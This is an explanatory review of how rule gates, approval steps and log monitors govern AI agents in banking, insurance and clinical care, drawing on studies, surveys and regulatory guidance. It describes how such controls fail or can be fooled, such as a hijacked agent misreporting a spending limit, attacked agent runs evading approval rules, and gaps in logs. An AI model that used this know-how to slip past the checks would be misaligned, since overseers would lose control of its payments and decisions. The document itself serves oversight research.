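A gate's reason can be true and still mislead if other rules would also have blocked the action. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing. Its assets are over the limit, and it owns a suitable home, and either fact alone rules it out. A model explained the refusal by the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the answer would still be no. In six of the seven rule systems in the study, at least 95% of the denials with several separate reasons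 had this property, so that fixing any single reason would not have changed the outcome. (These are shares of all possible combinations of facts, and real applicants may differ.)

Gates that run in order and stop at the first rejection, as in the airline experiment of Reddy and colleagues, can leave an incomplete record. If a €12,000 invoice comes from a sanctioned supplier and the limit gate runs first, the record will show only the limit rejection. A manager who approves an exception to the limit may not realise that there was a sanctions match. The sanctions gate would still block the payment at the next attempt, but the first record would mislead an auditor about what was at stake. The bank should run all the rule gates and log every one that rejects the payment, which takes little compute.

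### The Santander experiment

If gates produce better records than models do, moving decisions from a prompt to external gates should make the records more useful. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) tested this at Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish bank. They created five kinds of synthetic cases, including credit approvals, fraud alerts and sanctions checks. Each case had scores for risk and file completeness, and flags for problems such as money laundering. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case, and give its reasons.

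In one arm, the model received the policy in its prompt and applied it on its own. In the other, gates outside the model decided the clear cases. For example, they declined cases with a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag, and deferred cases with completeness below 0.15. Other components rejected arguments that were too short or repetitive, generated three candidate decisions for the model to score, and fixed the random seed in advance. Each arm handled 300 cases in each of four conditions.

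The main measure of the records was the share of deferrals that were empty. A deferral hands the case to a person, who needs to know what is missing and why it matters. A checklist scored the text for specific details, such as a number or a named flag, and for explanatory wording, such as "because" or "cannot determine". A deferral counted as empty if it scored below 0.3 out of 1 on either count. In one empty deferral from the prompt arm, the reason given for further review was "the complexity of the situation".

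The study scored the decisions themselves using the Matthews correlation, which is 1 when every decision is correct and about 0 when decisions are no better than chance.

| Condition | Empty deferrals, prompt | Empty deferrals, gates | Matthews correlation, prompt | Matthews correlation, gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 27.3% | 7.4% | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Higher risk scores | 50.0% | 13.5% | 0.44 | 0.83 |
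| Information removed | 45.3% | 8.8% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Cases near the cut-offs | 46.5% | 25.6% | 0.29 | 0.53 |

De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González consider the third row their central finding. When information was missing, the gated system still wrote informative deferrals, but its decision accuracy collapsed. They conclude that record quality and decision quality need to be measured separately.

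The conclusion is sensible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the table suggests. The study gave every deferral written by a gate a perfect score without running the checklist, on the grounds that the gates' templates always cite a value and a threshold. About 41% of the deferrals the model wrote itself in the gated arm were empty, which is no better than the 27.3% in the prompt arm. The overall share of empty deferrals in the gated arm was 7.4%, so gates must have written roughly four in five of them, replacing the model's text without improving what it still wrote itself.

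The fall from 27.3% to 7.4% could also be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop of 51 percentage points to a rise of 6. It is this wide because the prompt arm deferred so few cases (27.3% would fit three empty deferrals out of eleven). The difference was statistically significant only when information was missing.

Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee a useful deferral. In the study's example, the gate's output shows a completeness of 0.112, below the required minimum of 0.15, and includes a request for further documentation. It doesn't specify which document is missing, so a reviewer would know why the case had stopped but not what to request from the customer.

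The accuracy results have a similar weakness. The correct answers came from fixed cut-offs on the risk score, the flags and the completeness score, and the gates apply fixed cut-offs to the same three things. Real cases have no such answer key. But this overlap can't explain the whole gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose from 42.2% in the baseline to 90.9%, or 48.7 points, while gates decided only 32.7% of cases. Even if the gates corrected an error in every case they decided, at least 16 points must have come from cases the model decided, presumably with help from the other components.

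The collapse in accuracy is partly a result of the scoring. The team set the correct answers before removing information and didn't revise them. Removing information cut the completeness score to between 30% and 70% of its old value, so a typical case fell from about 0.52 to 0.26. Below 0.3, a gate defers the case, or escalates it if the risk is high. If the full file had justified approval, the team counted that deferral as an error, although a bank would want a half-empty file deferred. More deferrals by gates also meant more perfect scores for the records, so both halves of the central finding follow largely from the study's design.

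Reordering the same facts and softening the language about risk changed 33.3% of the decisions in the prompt arm and 26.0% in the gated arm. The bank should therefore store the exact prompt, because an auditor with only the facts of a case may not be able to tell why the model decided as it did.

### What a monitor can check later

The bank can also use its records to check old runs against new rules. If the compliance department writes a rule in December, it can test whether the agent's November runs would have broken that rule, as long as the records contain the facts needed to apply it.

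In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked published recordings of agents under attack against five general rules. They wrote the rules in a formal logic that can refer to earlier events. One rule forbids an agent from deleting anything without earlier approval, and others apply the same requirement to payments, sending data out, switching off protections and changing settings. They used an existing program called MonPoly for the checks, with no agent running.

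On AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). They flagged 79.2% of the harmless banking runs. This happened because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. A simple list of risky tools would have worked as well. The runs couldn't have contained an approval, because the user in AgentDojo gives a single instruction at the start and never speaks again. In τ-bench, where the user and the agent converse, the user gives explicit permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

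The rules were more precise when the recordings contained more information. Many recordings of the banking runs show which accounts the customer has dealt with before. Flagging only payments to unfamiliar accounts, instead of every payment, reduced false alarms in banking from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Such a rule is safe only if an attacker can't add entries to the history it relies on, so it should use only the results of lookups that the agent actually made.

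None of the three collections of attacks that the team examined records the time of each event. "Approved within the last 24 hours" is therefore impossible to check on any of them. The team proposes a minimum of twelve fields per event:

- the time, the session and who acted
- the tool, the action, the object and the recipient
- the source of the data and how far the system trusts that source
- the approval's identifier
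- the state before and after

The bank's record for the invoice has most of these, but it lacks the source of the account number and the level of trust in it. The bank may later need both to find out how many payments went to accounts that first appeared in an email. Adding a field now takes little work because the harness has the information when it makes the call, but the bank can't fill in that field for past records.

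### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU is making logging a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 of the AI Act requires these systems to technically allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". This requirement, like the Act's rules on human oversight, probably doesn't cover the bank's invoice agent.

The duty does not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it was originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, but the European Union postponed it in July 2026. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

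Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that launches a credit agent in 2027 might therefore avoid the duty for a while. Relying on this for long would be unwise, since replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change, and bank examiners have their own expectations.

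Zhao points out that Article 12 requires logs but doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent. Suppose the bank states that "a person approves every payment to a new account". An auditor can't test that until the bank specifies the policy and its version, which payments and period the claim covers, which records to check and who writes them, and what would count as a failure. A testable version would be that, according to the payment and approval systems' logs, every payment the agent made in November to an account number less than a week old had an earlier approval for that amount and account under policy 14.

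One payment without an approval disproves this claim, provided the approval log is complete. Confirming it is much harder because the auditor has to know that the payment log captured every payment and then match each one to an approval. If the bank lost an afternoon of the approval log while moving it to a new server, the auditor can't tell whether that afternoon's payments complied. Zhao advises reporting the claim as undecidable, naming the missing record, and treating its loss as a separate failing.

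## What have gates achieved in finance?

UK financial firms use agents widely but seldom let them handle money. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents.

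| What firms reported | Share of the 105 | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They have deployed agents | 80% | 84 |
| Agents support people's decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Agents act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Agents need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Agents have broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

One firm can be in several rows. The most common agents help with office work or write code, and 16% of firms use agents to communicate automatically with customers. No more than 9%, or about nine firms, use agents or plan to use them within the next year for sensitive work such as initiating payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

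A survey like this can show what firms have adopted and which controls they believe they have, but measuring how well those controls work would take logs and audited cases. The "predefined rules" figure is especially hard to interpret because the rules might be in a gate in front of a payment tool or only in a prompt, where nothing enforces them. The percentages are also shares of firms, so a bank with one agent has the same weight as a bank with a thousand.

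The sample is also small. A random sample of 105 firms would give the 46% figure a margin of error of about ten percentage points. This sample wasn't random, and firms with more to report may have been more willing to answer the long version. The Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

The least flattering answers are probably the most reliable, because a firm has little reason to look worse than it is to its regulator. Of the firms, 94% have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and about half reported periodic reviews. Without monitoring, a firm may not notice that a threshold it set using last year's cases no longer works.

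Outside suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems in the survey and 53% of those that firms class as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. About a third of respondents complained of limited transparency into external systems. A rule gate helps here because a bank can check a proposed payment without knowing how the supplier's model produced it. An uncertainty gate helps less because, if the supplier updates the model, a score of 0.93 may no longer mean what it did when the bank chose its threshold.

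### An insurance underwriter with hard stops

Underwriting is the decision whether to insure someone and at what price. In *Governing the Edge*, Singh and Bhowmick (2026) built a system that underwrites insurance for commercial property and vehicles in the United States. It applies ten rules. Six are "hard stops" that send the application to a human underwriter regardless of the system's confidence score, and the other four are warnings that lower that score.

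| | Property | Vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard stop | Frame building over three storeys; insured value above $10 million; more than four dwellings | More than 20 vehicles; a driver with two or more major violations in three years; a federal safety rating of "conditional" or "unsatisfactory" |
| Warning | Loss ratio above 70%; building over 40 years old with no renovation | Operating radius above 500 miles; average vehicle age above ten years |

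A small language model, Gemma 2, first reads the application and fills in fields such as the number of vehicles. Other agents score the risks. The compliance step then runs the hard stops as ordinary code and asks Gemma 2 to judge the warnings. It returns one of three results:

- PASS opens the path to the agents that analyse coverage and set a price.
- FAIL sends the application to an underwriter.
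- CONFLICT triggers one more check, and then goes to an underwriter unless the result is PASS.

Code determines the next step, so no model can skip ahead to pricing. This design is stricter than the usual agent loop, in which the model proposes each call and a gate accepts or rejects it. It suits underwriting because the steps are nearly the same for every application. After pricing, an uncertainty gate sends the case to a person if overall confidence is below 0.80.

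In one test case, a courier firm with three vans applies for insurance. Its main driver has a drink-driving offence from 2021, a reckless driving offence from 2022 and an at-fault accident from 2023. Gemma 2 records three major violations, which meets the code's threshold of two, so the application goes to an underwriter with a recommendation to decline. Claude Sonnet, given a single prompt and no gates, missed the violations and quoted a premium of $5,200.

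Singh and Bhowmick compared their system with that single prompt and with a pipeline that checks compliance only at the end. The 20 applications were synthetic, and one expert decided the correct answers.

| Type of case | Single prompt | Check at the end | Hard stops before pricing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straightforward approval | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Warning | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
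| Hard stop | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Low confidence | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All cases | 15 of 20 (75%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

The hard stops worked as intended, but the system as a whole was slightly less accurate than a single prompt. It also took 269 seconds per application, compared with 6 for the single prompt, mostly because Gemma 2 ran on a small local machine to keep customers' data private. The single prompt used a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates.

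Six cases is also a very small sample, so even with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%. Singh and Bhowmick stress that the hard-stop results are the same on every run, which is useful to an auditor, but the gate can also make the same mistake on every run. And a system can easily catch all six if it also rejects good applications. The pipeline with the late check caught all six and got everything else wrong, the same score it would have had by declining every applicant.

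That pipeline also undercuts one of the paper's main arguments, that rules built into the workflow catch more violations than a check at the end, because both approaches caught every hard stop. The early check does save the work of pricing an application that will fail, and it prevents a quote from going out by accident. The order would matter far more for a payment.

The poor result on warnings may be partly avoidable. All four warnings are numerical tests, apart from whether a building has been renovated. Code could check whether a fleet's average age is above ten years as easily as it checks whether there are more than 20 vehicles. The model could then handle only the decision about how to respond to a warning, which takes judgment.

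### The fields behind the rules

The largest remaining weakness is that the hard-stop code relies on fields that Gemma 2 extracted from the application, so a wrong field produces a wrong verdict. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a driver with exactly two major violations, and the model records only one violation in 3% of cases. Thirty applications that should have been stopped then go on to pricing, even though the code has no bugs.

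The model also has to apply part of the rule. The rule counts violations within three years, but the code receives only a total without dates, so the model has to determine which violations count. For an application made in 2026, at most one of the courier's three violations could fall within the previous three years, and the hard stop requires two. A safer design would extract each violation with its date and let the code count those within the three-year period.

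Even perfect extraction would only reproduce what the applicant wrote, so a driver who leaves a conviction off the form will pass. The prototype's tool for looking up driving records returns random synthetic data, and the hard stops don't use its output. Singh and Bhowmick plan to connect the rules to verified records. The airline's cancellation gate worked so well because it used the booking record and ignored the customer's claims, and an insurer's gate needs to use verified records in the same way.

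Missing records need their own rule. The courier gave no federal registration number, so the safety lookup returned "not rated". The hard stop covers only "conditional" and "unsatisfactory", so it would let an unrated firm through. The system lowered its confidence instead, which may or may not send a case to a person. An insurer that wants this gate to block unrated firms would add "not rated" to the list.

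The system took under five minutes per application, compared with a published estimate of about 40 minutes by hand. Singh and Bhowmick didn't time any underwriters, so the difference is not a measured saving. Every escalated application also still takes some of an underwriter's time.

### US guidance on models and agents

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks. In April 2026 it joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing their 2011 guidance on model risk, which covers how banks develop, test and monitor their statistical models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use both.

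The guidance also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In the invoice example, the agent is excluded because it is agentic, and the €10,000 limit because it is a simple rule. The guidance probably covers the component that scores the match between invoice and order if that component is a conventional statistical model, but not if it is a language model. A bank could therefore have a documented validation process for that score but none for the agent that proposes the payment.

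An agent outside this guidance is still subject to other laws, such as sanctions. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that existing departments, from legal to internal audit, must share responsibility for agents. It asks whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each agent in its critical processes. That is a fair test, since an invoice agent touches payments, procurement, compliance and IT, and each could assume that another is watching it.

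The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new term for AI, following an executive order, and doesn't mean a machine more capable than people. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stronger as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase, and that technical sophistication matters less. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

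Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors that a bank may consider, including autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and whether an action is reversible. A bank might apply them like this (the examples and controls are illustrative, not the OCC's):

| Agent | Effect of an error | Can staff undo it? | Plausible control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
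| Drafts internal summaries | A colleague reads something false | Usually | Spot checks |
| Queues supplier payments until 5 p.m. | A payment goes to the wrong account | Until 5 p.m. | Rule gates and monitoring |
| Sends instant payments | The money leaves within seconds | Rarely | Rule gates, and approval for unfamiliar accounts |

All three agents could run on the same model, and the third would still need the most control.

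The framework also mentions operating volume as a factor in how closely people should be involved. An agent that makes 100,000 payments a day can do more damage than one that makes ten, which is a reason for closer oversight. But Bank of England officials have warned that high volume also makes it unrealistic for a person to review every action.

Morrison Foerster notes that banks may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A bank needs to track both for a gate, because when forged invoices are rare, the gate can miss them and still have a low average error rate.

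The framework creates no new requirements or enforceable standards, and most of its suggestions use "may" or "could". It sets no error rate that a bank could cite to prove compliance, but it does indicate what examiners may ask. A bank could sensibly prepare by writing down what each agent may do, which data and tools it may use, and when a person must review or suspend it. Much of that can go directly into a rule gate's policy.

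### The FCA's approach

The FCA relies on existing rules and has no plans for AI-specific ones. Firms found it hard to work out how those rules apply to new systems, so on 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples come from its supervisory work, contact with firms and AI Lab, where firms can test systems.

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, whose analysis appears in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance has three themes:

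- the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers
- governance and accountability
- operational resilience

The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm to customers, inform them properly and support their financial objectives. Latham & Watkins expect closer supervision and advise firms to compare each AI use with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, also reports concern about firms relying too much on AI providers, which fits the survey's figures on outside suppliers.

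"Foreseeable harm" is as hard to put into a fixed rule as "suitable", because the same loan may help one person and ruin another who has just lost a job. A rule could send any customer with a recorded vulnerability to trained staff, but many vulnerable customers have no such record. Audits of outcomes would show whether the agent is treating some groups badly even though each decision passes its checks.

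The FCA addressed agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they built it or bought it. They should be able to show that they understand its autonomy, its risks and the controls it needs, in real time and under stress.

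Gate designers should consider how gates behave under stress. On an ordinary day, a bank might escalate 5% of payments and review them within minutes. During a fraud wave or an outage at the sanctions-screening service, the gates may escalate half of all payments. The bank then has to choose between a long queue and a looser gate, and it should make that choice in advance.

Technology companies may also need authorisation. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA's concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". An app that compares savings accounts might be unregulated at launch but become regulated when an update lets it move the money, as Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) also notes. A company could use a rule gate to block the regulated tools until it has permission to offer them.

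### When the customer has an agent

The FCA also asks firms to prepare to deal with customers' agents, whereas most discussion of gates assumes that a firm is controlling its own. According to Albu, a firm should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and who would be liable.

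Business Quarter reports that the FCA, in separate guidance for consumers, describes several ways to authorise an agent. For example, the customer can approve each transaction or let the agent act within preset limits. These two options resemble the human-approval gate and the rule gate, but here the customer sets the limit and the bank carries out the payment.

*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers. A limit protects them only if the party moving the money can enforce it. Suppose a customer allows an agent to spend up to £500 on a flight, and the agent instructs the bank to pay £620. If the limit exists only in the agent's app, the bank sees an ordinary request and pays. If the agent reports the limit to the bank, a faulty or hijacked agent could report £1,000. The bank needs to receive the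 limit directly from the customer, for example through the bank's own app, and check the payment against it in its own gate.

Consumers who must approve every transaction will probably get approval fatigue, as a bank's reviewers may. Preset limits are probably better for small, routine purchases, with approval required for new payees and large sums.

The FCA's Mills Review, as summarised by the law firm HSF Kramer, sets out a scale of human involvement. At level 4, a person is the "approver" who signs off on key steps, such as a transfer that the AI has prepared. At level 5, a person is the "observer", and the AI carries out approved actions and logs them for review. The scale describes who acts but not how much is at stake, so a firm would need to combine it with something like the OCC's emphasis on consequences. Observation is fine for an agent that moves £20 into savings each week, but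 it is a poor safeguard for a mortgage application, because the person would see the application only after the agent had submitted it.

### Claims from live systems

Accounts of live deployments more often describe what firms use than measure how well it works. *AI regulation in financial services*, by the law firm BCLP, describes tools at Zurich Insurance UK that extract data, route emails and flag missing information. It also reports that the Lloyd's Market Association uses AI to sort applications and score risks, while human underwriters make the decisions. These uses are plausible and cautious, but the claim that Zurich's tools improve accuracy is a company's account of its own product. An outsider would need error rates from before and after to assess it.

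Singh and Bhowmick did measure their gates in controlled tests, as did the Santander team for credit, fraud and sanctions decisions, but both used synthetic cases. Synthetic applicants don't adapt when a rule blocks them, and their files contain only the problems that a researcher thought to include. Good results on such cases justify a live trial, but they don't show how well the gates would perform in live use.

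Enforcement could eventually produce better evidence, since regulators can demand records that firms don't publish. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 financial companies. Their forecast is about AI in general and doesn't establish that any gate failed or that one would have prevented the failings.

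Even published figures from live use can easily mislead. Suppose a vendor reports that its gate blocked 500 fraudulent payments out of a million (the figures are invented). That count doesn't show how many frauds got through. If the bank audited a random sample of 3,000 allowed payments and found no fraud, the true rate among allowed payments could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 1,000 payments. In that case, the gate would have caught only a third of the fraud.

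A much larger sample would narrow the range, but a bank can't investigate 100,000 payments by hand. It could instead insert forged invoices, as it would to test its reviewers, and count how many the gate allows. It should then follow the real payments for several months, until most suppliers who didn't receive their money have complained, and count those cases. A credible report from a live system would give both counts, the number of legitimate payments the gate stopped, and the number of cases it passed to people.

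## What have gates achieved in healthcare?

Healthcare has produced evidence that finance mostly lacks, including a randomised trial that followed thousands of real patients. The gates differ in what they control:

| Design | What the gate controls | Who decides | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts in Kenyan clinics | A clinician's diagnosis and treatment | The clinician | Two studies of real visits |
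| Google's guardrailed AMIE | What an agent may tell a patient | A physician, after the interview | 60 simulated cases |
| Utah's prescription programme | Which prescriptions an agent may renew | The agent, within limits | A live pilot |

### Alerts on a clinician's decisions

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested Penda's AI Consult, a model judge that reads the patient's record while the clinician fills it in. Each time the clinician leaves a field such as the diagnosis or the medication, the judge (GPT-4o) returns a reason, a suggested action and a colour:

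- Green means no concern and shows a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concern and shows a bell, which the clinician can ignore.
- Red means a possible safety problem and opens a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Even red is a weak gate, because the clinician can acknowledge the alert and then keep the original plan.

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the other half, the judge ran silently, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

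| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. Together with the relative reduction, this implies the error rate fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%. The raters were evidently strict, but by their standard about half of the treatment plans still contained an error.

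Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups, so it probably doesn't explain the result. Note length might explain part of the result, since clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes and the raters saw only the written record. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

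The judge's colour-coded verdicts on treatment were informative but unreliable. Raters found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits where the last verdict was red, 54.0% where it was yellow and 33.6% where it was green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was around 30% whatever the colour, so those verdicts gave almost no information about whether there was an error.

### Getting clinicians to heed the alerts

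An earlier version of the tool waited for the clinician to press a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda made the new version run automatically, but this produced too many alerts. In testing, it repeatedly gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were normal for a busy clinic. The team rewrote the examples in the prompt to make the judge more lenient about history, but missing vital signs could still trigger a red alert.

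When the study began, 35–40% of visits still ended with a red alert unresolved, and the share was about the same among clinicians who never saw the alerts. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found two reasons. The system had slowed down under load, so its feedback came late, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already left for the pharmacy.

Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. It also appointed a colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate of unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Penda made these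 changes close together, so the study can't show which one mattered most.

The delay may have had serious consequences. During the first month, an infant with low oxygen levels died after a visit in which the judge had issued several red alerts that included advice to give oxygen. The pop-ups didn't appear reliably at the time, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

The tool also took up time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without.

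### Did patients do better?

Korom and colleagues found no clear effect on patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered.

A larger study of outcomes followed within weeks. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of nearly the same tool at 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The researchers counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis.

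Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the data were also consistent with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The team designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

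The written records did improve again. An expert panel was more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But better records don't necessarily mean healthier patients, especially since most people with a minor infection recover regardless of what is in their records.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it measured what the alerts achieve when clinicians are free to ignore them. A clinic that coached its staff might get better results.

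### Decades of overridden alerts

Clinicians have long overridden many of the warnings that hospital software gives about allergies and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts et al., 2006) reviewed the early research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

Many of those overrides are correct. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that US clinicians overrode about 53% of some 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged roughly half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. In the other half, the clinician should have heeded the warning, which suggests that people who see many pointless alerts start to dismiss useful ones too. A study of alert fatigue by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found direct evidence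 of this. Each additional reminder in a visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one.

The share of dangerous orders that an alert system prevents is the share it catches multiplied by the share of those alerts that clinicians heed. In an invented example, one system catches 95% of dangerous prescriptions but raises so many false alarms that clinicians heed only 10% of its correct alerts, so it prevents 9.5% of dangerous prescriptions. A second system catches only 60%, but its alerts are rare and usually right, so clinicians heed 80% of the correct ones and it prevents 48%. A vendor that tested both on stored records would conclude that the first was much better, because such a test measures what each system catches and not whether clinicians heed its alerts.

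Reducing false alarms may not be enough. Penda's clinicians fully followed only a fifth of alerts, although the alerts were mostly right, and even appropriate advice may not seem worth an interruption. For a few exact rules, such as one against ordering a drug to which the patient has a recorded severe allergy, a hospital could block the order until a second person approves it. Blocking is reasonable for alerts that are rare and nearly always correct, but it would be too disruptive for every yellow alert.

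### An agent that may not give advice

AMIE is a research system from Google that interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called guardrailed AMIE, which is allowed to ask about symptoms but not to give the patient a diagnosis or recommend tests or treatment for their case.

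The system has two gates. Before each reply goes out, a model judge checks it for individual medical advice and can revise it up to three times. After the interview, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The message goes out only if a physician approves it, with or without edits. The physician can also follow up with the patient directly.

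Patient actors played 60 scenarios three times each, once with AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Both groups had to follow the same restriction as AMIE. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done the interview.

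| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews with no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Interviews that definitely contained such advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (scored by a model) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

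The guardrail therefore failed, at least arguably, in six of AMIE's 60 interviews. These six were borderline cases, such as one in which AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of their blood pressure. Only one rater judged each interview, and when three raters had labelled older conversations for the same purpose, their agreement was 80%. "Individual medical advice" has no precise boundary, like "reasonable" in a statute, so no judge could apply it perfectly.

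Any advice that slips through reaches the patient before a physician has seen it. The second gate avoids this problem because ordinary software can hold the final message until someone signs it.

The comparison with clinicians is less meaningful than it looks, because physicians learn to test possible diagnoses aloud as they take a history, and those in the study had no training in holding them back or in working by text chat. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice.

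Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text chat. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so this isn't a direct comparison. Reviews of AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE's notes were longer.

It is less clear that the review improved the advice. Physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in about four of AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Independent raters thought 43.3% of AMIE's messages had not received appropriate edits. The reviewers caught invented details in the notes, and their edits improved recommendations for follow-up care. But on this evidence, the main benefit of the approval gate is that a licensed person takes responsibility for the advice. A hospital that also wants the gate to catch wrong diagnoses would have to show that its reviewers can do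 so.

Google has since tried AMIE with real patients under a different safeguard. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 adults before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version was allowed to tell patients about possible diagnoses. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it for reasons such as a risk of harm or a patient in distress.

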